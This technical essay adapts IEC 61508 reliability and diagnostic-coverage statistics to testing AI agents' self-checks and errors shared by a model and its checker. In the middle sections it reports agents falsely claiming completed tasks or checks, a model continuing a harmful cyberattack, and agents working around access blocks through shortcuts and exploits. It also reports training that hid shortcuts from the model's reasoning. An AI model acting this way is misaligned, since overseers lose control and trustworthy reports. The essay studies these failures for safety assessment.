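It takes about 3 million hours of operation to show with 95% confidence that PFH is below 10⁻⁶, the upper limit for SIL 2. A thousand copies of an agent could accumulate that in just over four months. Their hours can be added together because every copy has the same systematic faults, but only if the copies face the full variety of real tasks.

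Software that has worked reliably in one system can still fail in another. Ariane 5's navigation software had flown successfully on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and a value that depended on that velocity exceeded its 16-bit limit.

The third edition expands the rules on reusing software. IEC has moved TS 61508-3-1, an earlier specification on existing software elements, into Part 3 and extended it to SC 3 and SC 4. IEC has also revised the proven-in-use annex in Part 7, adding explanations and examples.

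#### Failure-free tests

If a function acts only on demand, testers can create the demands instead of waiting for them. The reasoning is the same as for field evidence of a diagnostic's coverage. To claim with confidence C that the function's failure probability on each demand is no higher than p, the tester needs n independent tests without a failure, where:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

This table gives the number of tests, without a single failure, needed to reach the upper edge of each SIL:

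| Target | Highest failure probability | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

SIL 1 and SIL 2 require surprisingly few test runs, and AI agents have an advantage because thousands of copies can be tested at once. Checking the results may take longer than running the tests. If a person needs 15 minutes to confirm that a run contained no dangerous failure, checking all the runs needed for 95% confidence would take about 750 hours for SIL 3 and about four working years for SIL 4.

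Showing with 95% confidence that a program's failure probability is below 1% takes 299 tests if none fail and 473 if one does. If the developers fix the fault, they have a new program and the count starts again.

Annex D of Part 7 in the 2010 edition sets conditions for using such formulas. The first is that the tests follow the operational profile, meaning each kind of demand appears as often as in real use. A model that behaves differently when a task looks like a test would break this condition.

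The tests must also be independent. Running three tasks a hundred times each shows a lot about how random sampling affects those three tasks, but it is not equivalent to testing 300 separate demands.

The testers also have to notice every failure. If they notice only half of the dangerous failures, 299 apparently clean tests support a claim of 2% instead of 1%.

#### Conservative Bayesian claims

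Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, an assessor with no prior opinion should give it about an even chance of running that long again without failure. They concluded that testing alone could not support claims such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the lower limit of the SIL 4 range.

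An assessor usually has some prior opinion, based on how the developers worked, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with test results. But the mathematics needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which few experts could honestly supply. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that needs only one statement from the expert, such as "I am 90% sure that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000". The calculation then uses the worst distribution that fits the statement.

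Before any tests, the worst case is that the other 10% of the probability belongs to software that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

This barely misses SIL 1. Software that always fails would not pass a single test, so test results quickly rule out the worst possibilities. After 299 tests without a failure, the most pessimistic distribution that still fits gives a probability of failure of about 0.0011, which is in the SIL 2 range and close to the expert's original figure.

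Most of the improvement depends on the expert's 90% prior confidence. Without any prior confidence, the method gives no useful limit, because the worst case could be software that nearly always fails but has avoided failure by extraordinary luck. For conventional safety software, the development methods behind its systematic capability can support the 90%. For an AI agent, an assessor would have little comparable evidence about how training produced its parameters. Versions of the method that start from a chance that the software has no faults are even harder to apply, since few people would give a language model much chance of being fault-free.

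### When the tasks or the model change

The main objection to all three routes is that conditions of use change. Suppose developers test the backup agent on tasks from a group of customers, and one in 1,000 of those tasks has a misleading folder name. The agent fails on 60% of the tasks with misleading names, or 0.06% of all tasks, so it has an 84% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If it passes, the developers claim a failure probability below 1%, which is true for these customers. But at the company where one task in 20 has such a name, the agent fails on 3% of tasks.

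One reply is to divide the demands into types and test each type separately. If the failure probability is below 1% for every type, it is below 1% for any mixture. With eight types, 95% overall confidence requires 503 failure-free tests per type, or 4,024 in total. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) developed a related method for finding a conservative limit when the test profile differs from the operational one. Neither approach covers types of task that nobody thought of, and users of a general-purpose agent will keep inventing them. The claim is therefore safest for an agent whose surrounding software rejects tasks outside the tested types.

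Model updates raise a similar problem, because an updated model is a new program that may lack some of the old one's desirable behaviour. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, as the system's behaviour drifts from what the developers tested. A new system prompt or an additional tool can also change an agent's behaviour, so the configuration includes prompts and tools as well as the model.

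The simplest answer is to freeze the whole configuration and repeat the tests after every change. Retesting an agent may take only a few days, far less time than collecting a new field record for a valve. But the testers need new tasks each time, because developers who have seen the old ones may have adjusted the new model to pass them.

Confidence in one version of a software system can't simply be carried over to the next, even if the new version seems better. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that even an assessor who is certain the new software is more reliable can be too optimistic if they use the old software's reliability distribution as the starting point for new tests. The paper proposes a conservative calculation that gives credit for the old record only as far as the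 assessor can justify confidence in the improvement.

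## Measuring an AI agent's detection of its own failures

An AI agent has no parts list and no handbook of failure rates, so anyone who wants a coverage figure for its self-check has to test the whole agent. Fault insertion carries over from hardware: testers plant failures in the agent's tasks and count how many it catches. The ratio has the same form as the controller's:

Coverage = dangerous failures that the agent stops or reports in time / all its dangerous failures

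### Dangerous failures and detection in time

Testers first list the actions that could do harm. For the agent that clears out old backups, these include deleting the only copy of a file, opening private files to other people, and confirming that a damaged backup is sound. The ratio excludes slow or clumsy routes to the right result. The list of irreversible actions may be short. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's Claude model classified almost a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

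The testers then list the ways in which the agent could come to take such an action, and plant examples of each:

| Failure type | Planted fault | Detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The request covers backups over a year old, but the agent's plan says a month | The agent corrects the plan or asks before it deletes anything |
| Wrong belief about the environment | An earlier note by the agent calls a folder a duplicate, but it holds the only copy | The agent compares the files and stops |
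| Exceeded permission | The agent's password also opens another team's folder, and the plan includes it | The agent leaves the folder alone, or reports the deletion while someone can still restore the files |
| Concealed shortcut | The agent has marked a backup as verified without running the slow verification | The agent reports this before anyone relies on the backup |

In the last case the agent may already have all the information it needs. The test is whether it reports what it did.

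Engineers doing an FMEDA sort failures as if the diagnostics did not exist. That is easy on paper when the self-test is a separate routine, but an agent's checking is mixed in with its work. Suppose testers run 100 tasks with a misleading folder name. In 40 of them, the agent looks at the files first and never plans to delete the folder. In the other 60, it sets out to delete the folder, and it catches the mistake in 30. Its coverage is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Counting the first 40 runs as detections would give 70%, but no failure occurred in those runs, so they should lower the agent's failure rate instead. Planting a finished mistake in the record of the agent's earlier steps, as in the table, avoids the ambiguity because every run then starts with a failure.

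The time limit depends on the action. If deleted folders stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, a same-day report lets someone restore them, provided someone reads it. Nobody can recall a sent email, so detecting the failure counts only if it stops the email from being sent.

Testers should also score each run from the state of the files. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that reported tasks as completed while the system showed otherwise. The same agents could also report a check they never made.

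### Needless stops

An agent that stopped on every task would have 100% coverage but be useless. The test must therefore also include tasks without faults and measure how often the agent stops or raises an alarm on them.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is modest. Suppose 30 tasks in 1,000 contain a dangerous failure, and the agent catches 27 of them but also stops on 10% of the sound tasks. That adds 97 needless stops, so only 22% of its stops are justified. People who have to respond to every stop may start approving the tasks without checking them.

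The safe failure fraction (SFF) would hide this problem. Under the 2010 definition, a needless stop resembles a safe failure, because the protection acts when it isn't needed. If needless stops were counted as safe failures, the agent's SFF would be 124/127, or 98%, compared with 90% if it never stopped needlessly.

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures that separate a monitor's effects. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. If every dangerous failure does equal harm, the example agent's safety gain is 0.027 per task, its residual hazard is 0.003 and its availability cost is 0.097. Testers can also weight the failures so that losing a company's accounts counts for more than losing an old slide deck, whereas a coverage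 percentage counts them equally.

### How many faults to plant

The numbers follow from the same formula as for failure-free tests, with a missed fault in place of a failed test. Showing at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence takes 29 independent planted faults without a miss, and each miss raises the number:

| Coverage to show, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
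| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The testers have to choose the number of faults in advance. If they keep adding faults until the results meet the target, the stated confidence no longer holds.

An overall detection rate can conceal poor detection of one failure type, since a set of 29 faults might include only two concealed shortcuts. To show 90% detection for each of the four failure types, with 95% confidence in all four results together, testers need 42 faults of each type without a miss, or 168 in all. For 99% detection, they need 435 of each, or 1,740 in all. They also need 59 sound tasks without a needless stop to show that the agent stops needlessly on fewer than 5% of such tasks.

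### Planted faults and real ones

These numbers mean little if the planted faults differ from the ones the agent really makes. Planting more faults in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Suppose an agent catches 95% of the times it exceeds its permissions but only 20% of the times it misreads instructions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a coverage of 57.5%. If nine in ten of its real failures are misread instructions, its coverage in use is 27.5%.

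Planting realistic mistakes within a failure type is harder than correcting the weights. Testers tend to plant mistakes they can think of, and those may be the obvious ones. A tester's mistake may also read differently from the agent's own work, and the agent might catch it for that reason alone. Copying real failures from the agent's logs helps with both problems, although the logs contain only failures that somebody found. McGough and Swern's test with pin faults had the same weakness, since it missed faults inside the chips.

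### Checks that agents write for their own programs

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) reports the closest published experiment to such a test. AI agents wrote programs to carry out tasks, improved them over several rounds, and then left them to run alone. In some versions, the agents were also asked to write down what the program relied on, with a check that would run at every step. An alarm from these checks would be the signal for the agent to return.

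The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did or delaying an observation, but kept the task achievable. A program counted as failing if its score fell below half its original value. Each failing program ran ten times, and the failure counted as detected if the checks raised an alarm at any point in at least half the runs. The study set no time limit for detection, so its figures are more generous than a safety assessor's would be.

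These are the results for OpenAI's coding agent Codex:

| Task | Failures | Detected | Alarms while the program still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 48% | 23% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 45% | 8% |
| Adding and removing servers for a simulated online service | 25 | 36% | 13% |
| AppWorld: compiling a daily report from several apps | 28 | 11% | 0% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 100% | 32% |

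The last column gives the share of changed environments in which the program still worked but the checks raised an alarm anyway.

Many of the missed failures were easy to see. In Seaquest, a one-line rule that raised an alarm when the program's successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7%. Given unlabelled records afterwards, Codex judged the program to be failing in 94% of the failing Seaquest runs and in 9% of the runs with harmless changes. Most misses occurred because the checks covered too few things. When the researchers added checks on 32 randomly chosen relations between recorded variables, most of the misses disappeared.

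Codex could usually repair the failures that its programs had not reported. When it was called back without any hint about what had changed, it fixed 69 of the 77 in Seaquest and all 92 in the server and AppWorld tasks.

Codex's coverage rose sharply when its instructions explained what the checks were for. When it was told that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back, it wrote new programs whose checks detected 94% of failures in Seaquest, up from 31%, and 100% in AppWorld, up from 5%. Needless alarms hardly changed in Seaquest and rose from 0% to 9% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation still missed between 84% and 100% of failures. A coverage figure therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and rewording a paragraph of those instructions calls for a new test.

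#### Two lessons about testing

The AppWorld result also shows how much a coverage claim depends on the failures being independent. The new checks caught all 122 failures. If the failures had been independent, this would have shown at least 97.6% coverage with 95% confidence. But they came from only 12 different changes to the environment, and many programs failed in the same way. The study's own 95% interval allows a miss rate of up to 37%, so the evidence supports a claim of 63% coverage. Eight independent faults, all caught, would give about the same limit in a two-sided calculation.

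The experiment also measured the effect of representativeness. The researchers wrote nine of the Seaquest changes themselves, and the rest came from isolated sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results. Codex's checks caught 61% of the failures from the researchers' changes and 41% of those from the rest. A developer who had tested only with faults they wrote themselves would have wrongly concluded that the checks reached the 60% band.

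### Errors that agents make unprompted

Testers can avoid the problem of artificial faults by studying errors that nobody planted. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 such errors from 1,259 recordings of agents browsing websites, editing documents and using desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one.

In one recording, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. It recognised the error one step later and returned to the airline's page three steps after that. Recognition here means acknowledging the error or making a correction clearly aimed at it.

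The agents resolved 725 of the errors, or 52%. The share was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. The agents visibly recognised 553 of the resolved errors first. The other 172 went away as the agent carried on, without a visible diagnosis. Duan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined agent that keeps switching between two product pages and eventually selects the one that meets the requirements. An assessor would hesitate to credit a diagnostic for those 172 errors. The 553 that the agents both recognised and resolved make up 39% of all errors.

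The agent usually recognised an error about one step after making it. That is soon enough for text entered in the wrong field, but too late for a payment or a sent message, where the same behaviour would earn no diagnostic coverage.

The desktop results also show why a ratio needs a failure rate beside it:

| Model | Recordings | Errors | Resolved | Left unresolved per 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
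| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 46% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 66% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 61% | 31 |

Sonnet 4.5 resolved a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 but left slightly more unresolved, because it made more errors overall. Engineers criticize safe failure fraction (SFF) for the same reason, since a device can have a higher SFF and still have more dangerous undetected failures.

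These were ordinary errors, few of them dangerous, and some of the models were well over a year old when the study came out. The study doesn't count needless corrections. The denominator also leaves out any error the annotators overlooked, and the agent probably missed those errors too if two models and a panel of researchers did. True coverage may therefore be lower.

### What a model reports about its own state

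A self-check that needs less computation could have the model state its confidence after each step and stop when the number falls. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this on maths problems with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step in each faulty solution, and its answers agreed with a human check in 28 of 30 cases.

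Theron counted an error as noticed if the model's stated confidence that it was still on track fell by at least 10 points at the wrong step. This could be measured for 1,683 errors:

| Model | Errors | Confidence fell at the error | Confidence fell at a comparable correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 429 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 551 | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 646 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
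| Phi-4 | 57 | 0% | 0% |

On average, the models reported at least 95% confidence in the step that was wrong. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because confidence barely distinguished right steps from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong step from the same position in a solution, the right one would have the higher confidence 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The models did respond to doubt when someone else supplied it. When Theron changed the stated confidence at the wrong step to 10%, the models corrected the error 4 to 23 percentage points more often than when the figure was 95%. The same edit at a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning and cut the share of problems solved by up to 23 points. Like Codex, the models fell short at detecting their errors. These are small models, though, and the strongest current agents may not do as badly.

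A low score on such a test doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on the internal states of a model answering questions. For one model and one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while asking the model scored 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A designer might get better coverage by reading the internal states directly, but that would be a different diagnostic that would need its own test.

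In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted faults directly in a model's internal activity. Lindsey told the model that thoughts might be injected, added the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A detection counted only if the model reported one and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time at the best setting. However, an injected concept is not a failure, and telling the model about a possible injection makes noticing it easier than it would be in the middle of a task.

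### Stopping to ask

For a failure to count toward coverage, the agent must respond to it as well as recognize it, so data on when agents stop are relevant. In 500,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped more often than people interrupted it.

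This looks like a diagnostic that reacts to difficulty, but it gives no coverage figure. Detection here means only that the agent stopped to ask a question. Nobody recorded whether the agent was about to make a mistake, or how many mistakes it made without stopping. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Claude's classification of the reasons for stopping suggests that many stops have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Clarifying a vague request accounted for 13%, and asking for approval before an action for 11%. Interruptions provide some evidence about the misses, since in 32% of them people supplied missing technical context or corrections that the agent had not stopped to ask for.

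Other incidents show agents continuing after warning signs appeared. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models tried to stop in some of these incidents. When the company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but continued the attack. The edited run would earn no credit under IEC 61508, because the system did not move towards a safe state, though it would count as a success if "detected" meant only that the model mentioned the danger.

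Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, covers agents on real websites. In some cases Claude reached data that required an access token or a fee. In others it used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own web tool, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form. When blocked, it mostly worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

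A blocked request should be the easiest case for a self-check, because the environment signals the problem and the agent only has to respond. Testers can't calculate a detection rate from the report, because it collects cases that went wrong and doesn't count the times an agent met a block and stopped. But they can use its real examples of agents exceeding their permissions as planted failures in tests, instead of having to invent them.

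### Training can wear a diagnostic down

Hardware diagnostics fail when a circuit breaks. An agent's can get worse while the developers are trying to improve the agent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in that reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the increase.

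If a shortcut counts as detected when the model's reasoning mentions it, coverage fell from 89% to 64%. The model took the shortcut anyway, so some other mechanism would have to read the reasoning and act on it.

Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. If actual shortcuts also rose by 26%, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts the model originally took.

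To support a coverage claim, testers therefore have to plant faults again after further training, even training unrelated to the self-check. They also have to identify shortcuts by examining the agent's solutions, because a count based on its reasoning would miss the important cases, where the reasoning doesn't reveal the shortcut.

### Beside the IEC's bands

Taken at face value, the measurements compare with the 60%, 90% and 99% bands like this:

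| Measurement | What counted as detection | Share detected | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, standard instructions | The program's checks raised an alarm in at least half the runs | 11–48% in four tasks, 100% in one | None in four, high in one |
| Cao and colleagues, purpose explained to Codex | Same | 94% and 100% | Medium and high |
| Duan and colleagues | The agent resolved the error | 55% on the desktop, 33% on the web | None |
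| Theron | Stated confidence fell by 10 points | 0–9% | None |
| Lindsey | The model reported and named the planted concept | About 20% | None |
| Google, before and after training | The reasoning mentioned the shortcut | 89%, then 64% | Low |

The three results at 90% or above all fall in the low band once sample size is taken into account. For the checks that Codex wrote after the explanation, the lower end of the 95% interval is 79% of failures covered in Seaquest and 63% in AppWorld. The eight Craftax failures would support a claim of about 69% coverage even if they were independent.

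The comparison is loose, partly because the IEC defined its bands for hardware failures. The IEC also ties each band to a list of faults that the test must find, and no standards body has written such a list for agents. A developer can therefore reach 90% by planting easy faults, and an assessor has no agreed list to check the result against.

The denominators also differ. The IEC counts only dangerous failures, weighted by how often they occur. The agent studies counted lost games, wrong reports, arithmetic slips and misplaced clicks, most of them harmless, and gave each one equal weight. These results don't show whether an agent is more careful with an irreversible deletion than with a text field, or less careful because it has misjudged which is which.

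Finally, the faults missed by a memory test with 90% coverage are scattered among thousands of chips, but when an agent's self-check misses one kind of mistake, every copy of the agent is likely to miss it. A second model might or might not catch it. Five kinds of change caused 187 of Codex's 295 Seaquest failures. An operator who encountered one of those five every day would have far more silent failures than the average rate.

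## Errors shared by an AI model and its checker

An agent's self-check may miss a mistake because the same misconception affects both the agent's action and the check. Suppose the backup agent deletes a folder called "old contracts" because it interprets "old" as "no longer needed". If the same model reviews the deletion, it may interpret the name the same way and approve. Engineers use the beta factor to account for shared causes of failure in two hardware channels, and a claim for a self-checking agent needs a similar figure.

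### A beta factor for self-checks

Let s, the shared-error fraction, be the share of the agent's dangerous failures whose cause also blinds the check. If the check detects a share d of the other dangerous failures, then:

Coverage = (1 − s) × d

Coverage can't be more than 1 − s, because d can't be more than 100%. If 30% of the agent's dangerous failures come from a misconception that the checker shares, coverage is at most 70%. If the check also misses 10% of the other failures, coverage is 63%. Even if the check catches all the other failures, s has to be 10% or less to reach the IEC's medium value of 90%, and 1% or less to reach 99%.

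The hardware beta factor limits how much a second channel can help, but self-tests may still detect a shared hardware failure. By contrast, s counts only failures that the check can't detect, so it limits coverage itself.

A shared misconception is also a systematic fault, so the value of s depends on the mix of tasks. The IEC's checklist for β covers only hardware, so testers would have to measure s.

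### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Early reliability calculations often assumed that the versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it ran on a million more. Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255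 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two cases.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but allowed for only one of the two possible values, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of the shared faults.

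Their table of shared failures shows that the choice of checker can greatly affect how many failures a comparison catches. One program from the University of California at Irvine failed on 97 cases. Two programs from the University of Virginia each failed on 94 of those cases, so comparing the Irvine program's output with either of theirs could have missed up to 97% of its failures. A third Virginia program failed on 53 other cases but on none of those 97, so a comparison with it would have revealed them all. Knowing which university each program came from would not have predicted this difference.

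#### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students criticised the experiment. They considered the problem too small, the programming too casual and 200 acceptance tests too few. They also conjectured that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study with six versions, the 82 faults removed before acceptance had included only one identical pair.

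In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, a lower rate than any published from the UCLA experiments. The students who wrote the programs had also tested them before the 200 acceptance cases. Most importantly, counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that studied 20 programs from four universities also found that failures were not independent.

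The reply is convincing on independence, but it doesn't show that a second version is useless. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested and advised caution about any reliability figure that assumes independence.

#### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ be the fraction of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input, and p the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use. For two separately written programs:

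P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs will almost always fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on about one input in 5,000, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A voting system would need 17 versions to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but would need only five if failures were independent.

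The same reasoning gives a value for s. Suppose every model gets the same 99% of requests right, and half of all models get each of the other 1% wrong. The average model then fails on 0.5% of requests, but a second model that works out its own answer fails on half of the requests that the first gets wrong. If their wrong answers match, s is 50%. A test on ordinary requests would rate the checker 99.5% accurate even though it misses half of the agent's failures, so testers have to measure s on tasks where the agent fails.

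### From the same conversation to a fixed rule

A designer can separate the checker from the agent to different degrees:

| Checker | What it still shares with the agent |
|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | Training, evidence and the agent's earlier reasoning |
| The same model with a fresh context | Training, and any evidence the agent passes on |
| Another model from the same developer | Probably much of the training, and the same evidence |
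| Another developer's model | Much of the public text used in training, and the same evidence |
| A fixed rule outside any model | The specification, and any data the rule reads |

In any row, the agent and its checker can still make the same error if they rely on the same faulty evidence. Suppose the agent wrongly recorded in an earlier note that the folder is a duplicate. If the checker receives that note and can't look at the files, it may approve the deletion even if it is another developer's model. Similarly, two processors that read the same faulty transmitter agree on the wrong pressure.

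#### The same conversation

The most direct measurements come from models reviewing their own work in the same conversation where they did it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for real software problems and rate whether each fix was correct. They scored how well the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it was asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. A faulty fix was therefore rated above a working one about 11% of the time in the single-response case, compared with 1% in a new conversation.

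The effect can be much larger in individual cases. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Models were more lenient when the work appeared in their own earlier turns of the conversation, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce this leniency. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

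*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures a "blind spot", the extent to which models fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in text from someone else. The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%, and appending "Wait" to the output reduced this by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

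If one word can remove most of the blind spot, the models usually had the knowledge to correct the error. In the coverage formula, this kind of leniency lowers d but not s, so a designer may be able to fix it without changing the model.

Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's fixes even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A test that uses only mistakes written by someone else could therefore miss an agent's leniency toward its own work and overstate coverage. At least some of the test failures should be ones the agent has just made.

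#### The same model with a fresh context

GPT-5's score of 0.99 in a new conversation is good evidence for this easy step, at least for short coding tasks. Khullar and colleagues didn't study long, multi-step tasks. The score also doesn't directly measure coverage, which depends on how low a rating has to be before the agent stops.

A fresh context can't remove misconceptions that come from training. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. When the same model wrote five programs, taking a majority vote among them achieved only 24% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given. Different prompts barely helped, so asking the same model to "think differently" does little to make its errors independent.

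These two results are compatible. Nogueira and colleagues measured whether a model repeats its mistakes when it writes a new solution, while Khullar and colleagues measured whether it recognises a faulty solution. A model may spot an error it would have made itself. Neither study measured s for dangerous actions such as deleting the wrong folder.

#### Another model from the same developer

The evidence for this step is indirect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards:

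| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which may explain part of the agreement. Whatever the reason, an error passes whenever the checker agrees with it.

After controlling for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. On HuggingFace, a shared base architecture added 8 points. Most of the agreement therefore remains between models from different companies.

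These percentages leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so they are not values of s. Suppose a checker is wrong on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of that half. It would share 30% of the agent's errors, which would limit coverage to 70%.

Similarity also affects how one model judges another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge written answers to 8,707 questions without giving them an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

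All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. They did not establish that similarity caused the higher scores, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as another model would probably accept more of that model's wrong answers.

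#### Another developer's model

Using models from different developers helps, but far less than it would if their failures were independent. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, compared with 24% for voting among programs from a single model. Even the best pairing was slightly less reliable than its stronger member alone.

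In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five agent systems, most of which ran models from different developers. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance test. In a million cases, two or more of them failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric error, drawing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

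Ron and colleagues also compared every pair of programs in which both had failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very poor program produced more than half of all the failures, and the other two could usually outvote it.

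Models also share mistakes outside coding. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation does not come from shared training, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The problem may get worse as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different developers. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. All of these models are older than the strongest current ones, which may agree on wrong answers more or less often than these studies suggest.

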